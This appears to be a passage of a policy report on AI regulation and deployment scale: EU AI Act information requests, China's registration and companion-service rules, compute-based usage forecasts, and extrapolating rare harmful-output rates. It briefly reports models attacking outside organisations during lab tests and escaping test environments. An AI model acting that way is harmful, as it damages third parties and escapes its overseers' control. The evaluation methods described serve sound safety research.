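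The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026) reported on August 26, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had received them. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The questions on monitoring come closest to covering how much a model is used, since a developer can hardly describe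 its monitoring without some account of the model's traffic.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked outside organisations during the companies' own tests. The number of customers had no bearing on these attacks. By mid-October the EU was investigating the incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters that the risks at present lie mainly in cybersecurity. Given that priority, the AI Office has little reason to start with a popular model of modest ability.

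No fine or recall under these powers has become public, and neither has a designation for reach. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list does not seem to have appeared yet. One likely reason for the lack of designations is that the most popular services run largely on models from frontier companies, whose strongest models already pass the compute threshold. Designation for reach would matter only for a widely used model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, such as a small model that a company offers for free.

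The Commission has applied a user threshold to ChatGPT under another law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online safety. On August 31, it designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* explains that ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web in response to a prompt. OpenAI has four months to comply with additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' mental health. These risks overlap with the harms that concern Röttger and colleagues. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue, twice the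 percentage for general-purpose models under the AI Act.

This designation applies to a service, so it stays in place when OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT. It does not cover the same model in other companies' products. It also comes after a service has grown, whereas a release review happens when the developer can only estimate future use. China also uses user numbers to determine when a service needs an assessment, including services that are already available.

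The 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus or Digital Omnibus, made little difference to how a model acquires systemic-risk status. The Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52. The package mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to August 2, 2028 for systems inside regulated products and to December 2, 2027 for the rest, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Leaving job applicants out of the reach count is more serious for now, because the recruitment rules that would protect them do not yet apply.

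User numbers affect who supervises an AI system. The AI Office, rather than a national authority, oversees systems built into very large platforms and search engines, a change the Commission proposed as part of the Omnibus. When a service passes 45 million users in the EU, its AI features can therefore come under a different regulator.

### The case against reach as a criterion

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the compute threshold alone could soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. A criterion based on the number of users would add more models, chosen for how widely they are used.

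Some of the duties would also fit these models badly. Röttger and colleagues found that attack testing and the protection of model weights matter mainly for frontier capabilities, although they considered most of the other duties general enough to cover bias. In the third draft of the Code, the risks that every developer had to assess all came from frontier capabilities, while discrimination was among the further risks they could consider. The developer of a popular homework chatbot might therefore spend most of its effort showing that the chatbot cannot help to build weapons. The final Code partly addresses this by exempting a model from its security measures if it is weaker than one whose weights anyone can download.

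The AI Office might struggle with the extra work. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Collecting a monthly spreadsheet from a few hundred companies takes little work, but judging whether a chatbot is politically biased in 24 official languages takes many more people, and the results would be contentious. The US government already accuses the EU of targeting American companies and restricting free speech through its online safety law.

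The pace of model releases is a further difficulty. Röttger and colleagues want to reassess reach about once a month, because use rises and falls. Under Article 52, a developer must wait at least six months after a designation before it can ask the Commission to reconsider. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 to its GPT-6 models within months, so a model could easily stay designated for its reach after it is no longer popular. Counting users separately for each model also rewards developers for releasing new versions often. If the authority treats each version as a separate model and the threshold is three million users, a developer with six million users spread evenly over three versions stays below it.

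Supporters of the criterion can answer that the Digital Services Act leaves a gap. A model used in 100 apps with a million EU users each could reach up to 100 million people, though none of the apps would come near the 45 million threshold. An undetected bias in the model would affect all the apps at once. Of these methods, only adding up users across apps, as Röttger and colleagues propose, would identify such a model.

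Most of the objections concern the duties that apply once a model passes the trigger. They are much weaker against the monthly reports, which most companies could compile from records they already keep. The Commission could collect the figures without designating anyone, and could ask for the numbers of requests and tokens as well as users, which would reveal the company with 50,000 agents. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows the authority to demand such reports, so the Commission might first need a change in the law.

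## China: registration of AI services and assessments triggered by user numbers

In the EU, a large number of users can count towards giving a model a stricter status, but no model seems to have received that status for this reason. Since July 2026, China has required a safety assessment of any companion service (a chatbot that offers continuing emotional company) that reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. User numbers do not trigger an assessment for other public chatbots. Their developers must register them before opening them to the public, and the examination at that stage covers the training data and the model's answers.

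### From application to registration number

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, keeps the register under interim rules that took effect in August 2023. According to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), systems that could influence public opinion or mobilise the population must be assessed and registered. This criterion seems related to audience size but includes no figure, and it covers small services too. All public-facing models have had to file before launch since 2023, according to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, a study of more than 6,000 filings. The register does not include systems that a company uses only internally.

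A developer starts at the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. If it offers its own model, it needs a filing with the national office. If its app only calls a model that already has a national filing, the local office registers the app. Once open, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to the Administration's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on the filings of September and October. A covered service cannot lawfully open until it completes this procedure, so registration is an approval. The notice lists only completed filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many applications officials rejected or sent back.

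The register has grown quickly. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the June figures from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and later figures from ABC Color and the regulator's notice.

| Date | Services with a national filing | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
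| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These figures count services, so a chatbot with 300 users and one with 300 million each add one to the total. The faster growth of the local column suggests that developers are building registered models into more products, but the notice describes no step at which officials reassess a model because many apps depend on it.

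Officials have some figures on use. In January, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reported 1.439 billion registered users and 746 million calls a day for the city's leading models. Only 602 million people in China used generative AI at the end of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026), so the total must count many people several times or include dormant and foreign accounts. Because every app has to name the model behind it, the regulator could ask each app's operator how many users it has and add up the figures for each model. Röttger and colleagues want this total for the EU, but nothing in the notice suggests that China's regulator calculates it.

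### A test of 2,000 questions

The national standard GB/T 45654, which took effect on November 1, 2025, contains the tests that support registration. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside universities and state institutes, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

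Much of the standard concerns training data. A developer must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and must drop the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer then filters all the remaining data. Testers check the filtering by reviewing at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and 96% must pass. Software also checks at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that sample must pass.

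The standard lists 31 risks in the model's answers. The first eight are violations of "socialist core values" and the next nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, breaches of privacy, defamation and, for services such as medical information, seriously inaccurate content. The developer must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the rest. It must update the bank every month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

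The minimum of 2,000 test questions is the same for every service. Suppose each user sends ten requests a day, one request in a thousand touches on a listed risk, and a model that barely passed answers a tenth of those badly. A service with 1,000 users would then give one bad answer a day, and a service with 100 million users would give 100,000. The real numbers should be lower, because test questions tend to be more provocative than ordinary ones and because the 90% requirement applies to the model's raw output, before any filter on the finished service. But the larger service would still give 100,000 times as many bad answers as the smaller one. To give only one a day under the same assumptions, it could answer only one in a million risky requests badly, and showing that would take three million clean answers, or 1,500 times the minimum number of questions.

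The standard touches on use after launch. A provider must employ monitoring staff in numbers "appropriate to the scale of the service", but the standard sets no ratio of staff to users. The provider must also warn users that it will suspend those who keep entering illegal content, either many times in a row or more than a certain number of times in a day. This limits retries, but each provider picks its own number. After an important update to a model, the provider should organise a new in-house assessment, but growth in users does not require one.

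Qian found that the filings cover families of models rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry in the register. A developer could therefore file a modest model, replace it with a much better one from the same family and see use multiply without a new entry.

### Registration as control of content

Critics see the register as a tool of political control, and the documents largely support this view. The risks under "socialist core values" include inciting the overthrow of the socialist system and harming the national image. CSET's translation of a draft standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, includes a comment that the standard's idea of safety extends to censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Qian likewise concludes that the register's purpose is to monitor AI's impact on public discourse and social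 stability.

Developers can't get around this by making a model avoid politics. The standard calls for at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must not refuse. The second set covers China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model has to answer these questions without producing forbidden content.

The test covers more than political control. Of the 2,000 questions, at least 400 must concern core values, at least 450 discrimination and at least 280 the other fourteen risks. Developers can distribute the remaining 870 as they like. European regulators would recognise many of these concerns. But none of the 31 risks is specifically about a model's ability to hack or to help build a weapon, so officials would learn little from the test about the danger that led the United States to restrict Mythos.

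CSET also doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable, because competition in the Chinese industry is fierce and its models change quickly. Censors have reason to care about audience size, since a forbidden answer does more political damage when millions read it. But the standard leaves that problem to filters and monitoring staff once the service is running.

### The rules for companion services

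China has mostly regulated AI one application at a time. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) trace the sequence from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to synthetic media in 2023 and companions in 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft companion rules, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), on December 27, 2025. Article 21 of the draft contains the user thresholds. The regulator and four other departments issued the final version on April 10, 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). The final version took effect on July 15.

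City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, shows that the thresholds survived unchanged as part of Article 22. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction. A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to its provincial office in any of these cases:

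- it launches a companion service or adds companion features
- new technology changes the service substantially
- the service has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- the service may endanger national security or the public interest

An office can also demand an assessment at any time. Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, an analysis for companies, treats the assessment as separate from the filing of the model because the assessment deals with dangers such as self-harm and emotional dependence. The provider must report how many users it has, their ages and how long they spend on the service. Asking about hours of use is sensible, because a lonely person who talks to an AI companion for five hours a day is at more risk than one who tries it twice.

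The law firm Han Kun (2025), commenting on the draft, noted that the user threshold is easy to judge, unlike vaguer tests such as a "major change". How to count users is less clear when the companion is one feature of a larger app. If every user of the app counted, ByteDance's general chatbot Doubao, with 382 million monthly users, would be far over the threshold.

Song and Wen (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, report that Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would switch off user-made "agents" on the day the rules took effect, and that Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. These agents were characters that users set up to talk to, not the kind that carries out long tasks with tools. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, said companies preferred to stop altogether because of the cost of compliance and the vagueness of the term "emotional interaction". Mondaq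 adds that some companies moved the characters into separate apps. In September and October, one companion service completed a national filing. The rules probably reduced the use of companions, at least for a while, because the largest companies withdrew them around the time the rules took effect, not because of the user threshold.

### A trigger compared with a forecast

A reviewer who relies on a forecast of user numbers must decide before anyone has used the product. The developer may guess badly, or guess low to get an easier review, but officials can set conditions before the first user signs up. An assessment triggered by user numbers relies on the provider's own count instead, so services that never become popular avoid it. Reviewers can also examine complaints and records of real conversations, but by then many people are already using the service.

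The Chinese rules require an assessment at launch and another when user numbers reach a threshold. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, also describes these as the two main occasions for a report. The launch assessment has to cover user numbers, but a new service has no users yet, and the rules don't ask the provider to estimate how many it will have.

How much the delay matters depends on the speed of growth. If a service has N users when it reaches the threshold, the assessment takes d weeks and the number of users doubles every T weeks, it has N × 2^(d/T) users when the report is ready. With N at 100,000 and an assessment of six weeks, the results are these:

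| Time in which users double | Users when the assessment is ready |
|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 117,000 |
| 6 weeks | 200,000 |
| 2 weeks | 800,000 |
| 1 week | 6.4 million |

The trigger works well for services that grow slowly. With the fastest growth, 98% of the users a service has at the end of the assessment joined during it. To have the report by the time such a service reached one million users, officials would have to set the threshold at about 15,600. A service that calculates its monthly user count only at the end of each month may also notice up to a month late that it has crossed the threshold.

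The rules make this problem worse because they set no deadline for the report and let the service keep growing in the meantime, whereas staged approval would make it wait. They also do not require the provincial office to approve the report. The office must review reports once a year, and can order a new assessment or inspect the company. App stores provide an earlier check because they must verify that a companion app has done its assessment, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

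The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) even when someone has come to harm. Officials can also require a provider that commits a violation to suspend new account registrations, which could matter more to a growing company because it would keep the company from adding users. Officials can use this limit on volume only as a punishment, not because a service has become large.

The text also sets no threshold above 100,000 monthly users, so a service that reports at that point could grow to 100 million without having to report again, unless officials read the rule as a continuing duty or demand a new report. Users are counted per service, which leaves the same gap as in the EU's Digital Services Act. Twenty companion apps with 90,000 monthly users each could share a faulty model without any of them reaching the threshold for active users.

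Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for unclear definitions and uncertainty about whom they regulate. They propose a risk evaluation in advance and separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which could extend the rules to a company whose model runs in many small apps. The current text relies on age to identify vulnerable people, and they want it to consider users' mental state as well.

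The thresholds in the companion rules count only people, so, like the EU's reach criterion, they do not capture use by agents. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that Doubao processes more than 180 trillion tokens a day, about four times the traffic through Google's APIs, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of use. That is around 470,000 tokens a day for each monthly user, far more than people use by chatting, so most of the traffic must come from companies' software and agents. On July 23, Beijing issued measures to speed up agent development.

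## Estimating how much a released model will be used

China's companion rules count users after a service has opened. A reviewer who wants to consider deployment volume before release has three practical ways to forecast it: start from the previous model's traffic, extend the growth of published usage figures, or calculate how much use the developer's computers could support. Using the previous model's traffic would have been off by a factor of three to five in two well-documented cases in 2026. Extending growth curves for whole services was more accurate, while the capacity calculation gives only a very uncertain upper limit.

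### The previous model's traffic

The simplest forecast assumes that a new model will get about as much traffic as the one before it. This works for the first days if the developer swaps models inside an existing product. According to *Codex at Four Million* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI made GPT-5.5 the default model in every version of its coding agent, Codex, on April 23, 2026. A reviewer with OpenAI's records for the previous model could have predicted the number of requests on the first day fairly well.

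A forecast that adds general growth to the older model's traffic is too low when people find the new model good enough to use for more things. Google's *Q4 earnings call* reports that Gemini 3 Pro consistently processed three times as many tokens a day as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's total API traffic grew by only 43% in the last quarter of 2025, so this method would have forecast less than half the real figure.

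Codex grew even faster after OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Codex in early February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 4, weekly users had more than tripled and weekly tokens had grown fivefold. More than a million people downloaded the Codex desktop app in the same weeks, so the new model may not account for all the growth.

More efficient models make usage harder to forecast, because they can do the same work with fewer tokens. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing, which puts the cost per task of Opus 5.5 about 40% below that of Opus 5. Part of this saving comes from a lower price and part from greater efficiency. Cheaper tasks also encourage customers to give the model more work, so a reviewer should forecast tasks and tokens separately.

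### Adoption curves

OpenAI and Google publish enough figures to draw rough growth curves. The table combines Google's quarterly reports to investors, including Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) and Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), with figures from OpenAI (2025) and a spring 2026 post by OpenAI. The first two user figures count ChatGPT users, and the last counts users of all OpenAI products.

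| Published | OpenAI's weekly users | Tokens per minute, OpenAI's API | Tokens per minute, Google's APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 800 million | 6 billion | 7 billion |
| Winter 2025–26 | – | – | 10 billion |
| Spring 2026 | 900 million | 15 billion | 16 billion |
| Summer 2026 | – | – | 22 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.2 billion | – | 32 billion |

Between autumn and spring, ChatGPT's users grew by an eighth, while OpenAI's API traffic grew two and a half times. API traffic had already been growing faster than users. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) reports that Sam Altman gave 2023 figures of 100 million weekly users and 200 million tokens a minute. By October 2025, weekly users had grown eightfold and API tokens per minute thirtyfold.

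Google's figures allow a test of the method. In the winter, an analyst who knew only that traffic had grown from 7 to 10 billion tokens a minute and assumed the same percentage growth in each later quarter would have predicted 29 billion for the autumn, 9% below the actual figure of about 32 billion. The same calculation in the spring, after a faster quarter, would have given 41 billion, which is 28% too high. Both errors are small enough for a reviewer to accept, but they are for all of Google's API traffic, not a single model.

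Anthropic's own plan was further off. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year and had seen 80-fold growth. VentureBeat explains that the 80-fold figure is the first quarter's growth in revenue and usage, annualised. If that is a compound rate, usage tripled in the quarter instead of rising by the planned 78%, and by the end of March it was about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for. Amodei blamed the unplanned growth for the company's shortage of computing power.

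The surge did not last. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. The second quarter's pace implies that about $4.8 billion of this came in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second. Had the 80-fold rate continued, third-quarter revenue would have been about $43 billion. Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* puts it at $17.0 billion, much closer to the $15 billion that tenfold annual growth from the first quarter would have given. Revenue is only a rough guide to use, and Anthropic might have sold more with more computing capacity, but a single exceptional quarter is a poor basis for a forecast.

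OpenAI, by contrast, overestimated its growth. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays that the company missed its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that it was on the verge of reaching a billion in the middle of 2026. It had between 800 and 900 million users at the deadline, which was 10% to 20% short. Its API traffic more than doubled during roughly the same months, but a reviewer who saw only the user figures would have concluded that growth was disappointing.

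Token counts can mislead too. The Decoder argues that Google's monthly total, 1.3 quadrillion in October 2025, mainly measures computing effort. A model that reasons at length can use many times more tokens to answer the same question than one that doesn't.

### The ceiling set by computing capacity

A developer cannot serve more requests than its computers can process, however popular its model becomes. The number of agents it can run at once is at most the number of accelerators (chips built for AI) times the tokens each can produce per second, divided by the tokens per second that one agent needs.

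The research institute Epoch AI has published most of the figures needed to estimate this for OpenAI. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing power equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 44% of OpenAI's capacity went to inference (running finished models) and the rest to training and experiments. At that share, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of about 770,000 H100s for inference.

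The estimate of chip speed comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which models all 3.4 million of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. Each Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 H100s, so together they equal 8.6 million H100s, and OpenAI's inference capacity is about 9% of that total. Epoch AI assumes that a user needs at least 35 output tokens per second, and the table uses the same speed for an agent.

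| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | All Blackwell chips, output tokens per second | OpenAI's 9% | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion | 1.8 billion | 51 million |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 530 million | 15 million |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent session) | 0.5 billion | 45 million | 1.3 million |

At most around 15 million typical coding agents could therefore run at once. This maximum falls to about 560,000 if the fleet, the inference share (27%) and the request length are all at the low end, and rises to 64 million if all three are at the high end.

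The real ceiling is probably in the lower half of this range. The calculation assumes that every chip is busy day and night, and that older chips produce as many tokens per unit of computing power as Blackwell chips do. Epoch AI also thinks Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, and a larger model produces fewer tokens on the same hardware. Still, the middle row's 46 trillion tokens a day is within the range of 10 to 100 trillion that Epoch AI's earlier study estimated from 480,000 H100s and the likely size of GPT-5. The same study used ChatGPT's message count to estimate GPT-5's actual traffic at about 20 trillion.

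The estimate depends most on the number of tokens that an agent handles. Between the first and last rows, requests become 16 times longer and output falls by a factor of 40, because the chips must process all the input and keep accessing it while they generate output. The output needed per task also varies widely. In tests by METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. With 46 trillion tokens a day, OpenAI could complete 460 million such tasks at the lower figure and 46 million at the higher.

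The other assumptions matter less. Raising the inference share from 27% to 44% raises the ceiling 1.6-fold, and the number of chips is uncertain by a similar factor. If the whole 40% saving on Opus 5.5 came from efficiency, the same computers could do 1.7 times as many tasks. Efficiency and new hardware matter more over a year, since Epoch AI finds that the world's inference capacity for a fixed model grows 3.4-fold annually.

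Assuming a faster speed for each agent lowers the number of agents but not the total work they do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 500 words per second by the end of 2027. At that speed, the 530 million tokens per second in the middle row would support only about 800,000 agents, each working about 19 times faster.

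A developer can also increase how much usage it can serve after a review. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses a single pool of computers for training, research and serving customers, and estimates that customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. If Anthropic moved research capacity to customers, it could serve several times as many requests without buying more chips. It can also buy more capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, including $5 billion for short-term capacity. A reviewer who added up only the long-term contracts in June would have missed about half of the quarter's spending.

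If a company has spare computing capacity, the ceiling that capacity sets may be far above actual use. Epoch AI calculates that Google's entire traffic would need only about 130 million output tokens per second, less than 1% of what the world's Blackwell chips could produce for short requests. Anthropic, however, says in its filing that customer demand exceeds its available computing power, so a forecast of its capacity is close to a forecast of use. This may become more common, because Epoch AI's proxies suggest that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply.

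### Why user counts miss agents

Agents use far more tokens per person than chatbots do. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million each per day. For ChatGPT, Epoch AI's earlier study assumed 4 billion messages a day of 4,000 tokens each, or about 20,000 tokens a day for each of its 800 million weekly users. By these figures, the average Meta employee used roughly 1,200 times as many tokens as the average ChatGPT user. If a developer expects 10 million users, the reviewer can't estimate the token volume without knowing whether they will use agents or chatbots.

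People within one company also differ in how much they use models. Some Apple engineers are allowed up to $300 of tokens a day, according to reports cited by Epoch AI, while Claude Enterprise users who do not write code average under $75 a month, according to Anthropic's filing. An engineer using the full $300 a day would reach $75 in a quarter of a day.

Use can also grow much faster than the number of users. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, according to Anthropic's amended filing, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Its staff had grown only about fivefold since the end of 2024. A switch to more expensive models can explain at most a small part of the increase.

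Anthropic's customers show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports a "net revenue retention" rate of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. Lists limited which organisations could access Mythos, but at this rate those same organisations could produce nine times the revenue within a year.

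A better forecast would use the number of tasks and the tokens used per task. A developer can measure both during a limited preview, and the distribution of tokens per task becomes clear after a few thousand tasks. The number of tasks after release is harder to predict, since it depends on how many a company hands over to software that starts agents automatically.

### Replaced models, cloud resale and open weights

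Even after release, it's difficult to say how much use a model has caused. When a developer makes a new model the default, it receives requests that people would have sent anyway. Codex went from 3 to 4 million weekly users in two weeks, and Vaughan lists GPT-5.5 as one of three causes of April's growth. By June, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many would have come without the new model. To assess errors and downstream load, a reviewer should consider the extra use and any change in the failure rate on existing requests. A forecast of the model's total traffic doesn't separate extra requests from existing ones.

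When cloud companies resell a model, the count of its use is split between several firms. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power Microsoft uses to host OpenAI's models could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. It also attributes 20% to 25% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue from running models to sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic books all of that revenue as its own. OpenAI used to receive 20% of Microsoft's revenue from hosted models but has received none since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, so estimates of OpenAI's volume based on its revenue now miss all the traffic through Microsoft.

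Usage is hardest to estimate for open-weight models, because copies run on computers that the developer does not know about. Model routers, which pass each request to one of many models, can count the open-weight traffic they handle, but this is a small sample. OpenRouter, one such service, analysed 100 trillion tokens in a report that Epoch AI cites, while the newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers process about 400 times as many in a quarter. Hardware sales do not give a useful upper limit either. Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which OpenAI used about 13%. Epoch AI lists open-weight models among the likely uses of the capacity outside the leading laboratories, but does not estimate the share of each use.

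### What developers disclose, and who asks for a forecast

Published figures more often describe companies and services than individual models. Google reports tokens per minute for all its models together, and compares Gemini 3 Pro with 2.5 Pro as a ratio without giving a total. Anthropic's filing groups customers by how much they pay, and more than 11,900 of them each brought in at least $100,000 in a year. The filing names the company's main chip suppliers and the sums involved, but doesn't state its capacity in gigawatts or how it divides computing power between research and customers. The filing shows that Claude's use is growing quickly, but not how many requests any one Claude model receives.

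Apart from the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for a description of expected use, no published American, European or Chinese rules call for developers to forecast how much a model will be used.

Developers could supply an estimate of use with little extra work, since they already forecast demand to buy computers. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, and a company is unlikely to do that without some estimate of demand. These estimates are commercially sensitive, particularly for a company that is selling shares, so a developer would probably agree to show them to a regulator in confidence but not to publish them.

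A useful forecast would give ranges for users, tasks and tokens, and state the assumed number of tokens per task and the computing capacity set aside for the model. It would treat default replacements and cloud resale separately. The reviewer can judge whether the figures are too low by asking for the developer's forecast for its previous model and the traffic that model received.

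## Forecasting failures at deployment scale: two experiments

To turn a forecast of use into a forecast of harm, a reviewer also needs the model's failure rate, which a test of ordinary size cannot measure if it is low. Researchers at two developers have tested ways to estimate low rates. At Anthropic, Jones and colleagues tested up to 1,000 queries and extrapolated to as many as 500,000. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model and counted the bad answers. Anthropic's extrapolations usually came within a factor of ten of the true value. OpenAI's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst was 21 times too low. Neither team could check its method against the billions of requests that a large service handles in a day.

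### How close each query comes to a failure

An ordinary safety test records one answer per query, so each query either passes or fails. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same query differently each time. Jones and colleagues measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.001 produces that behavior about once in a thousand tries, so it would almost certainly pass a test with one try per query.

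These probabilities give several measures of risk for n queries. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them, which corresponds roughly to the most effective harmful prompt that any user finds. It matters more for a determined attacker, who can find a good prompt and repeat it. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, so it suits ordinary users, who mostly ask once. The team also forecast behavior frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5.

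Measuring an elicitation probability of 0.0001 by asking repeatedly would take tens of thousands of answers for every query. For most of the experiments, the team instead chose one harmful sentence for each topic in advance and calculated how likely the model was to write exactly that sentence. This takes little compute because a language model already assigns a probability to every possible next token. But the calculation leaves out the many other wordings that could convey the same information.

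### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

The forecast relies on a regular pattern among the most dangerous queries. For each query with elicitation probability p, the team calculates a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities, so one in a million and one in a billion are easier to tell apart.

Let S be the share of queries that score above some value ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of S often falls along a straight line:

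log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because high scores are rare. If a is −4, queries that score one point higher are about 55 times rarer. Among n queries, roughly one falls in the top 1/n, so the score Q of the worst query satisfies

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) equals −log n, this gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a

A tester ranks the queries by score, draws the line through the ten highest and reads off the score Q for any larger n. The formula p = exp(−exp(−Q)) converts this score back into a probability.

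For illustration, suppose the line has a = −4 and b = −15.8. For 1,000 queries, log n is 6.91, so Q is −2.22 and the highest elicitation probability is about 0.0001. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so Q is −1.07 and the probability is about 0.05. The same line gives an average elicitation probability of 3.3 in a million, which is used to calculate the last column.

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Chance of at least one failure, one answer per query |
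|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 96% |

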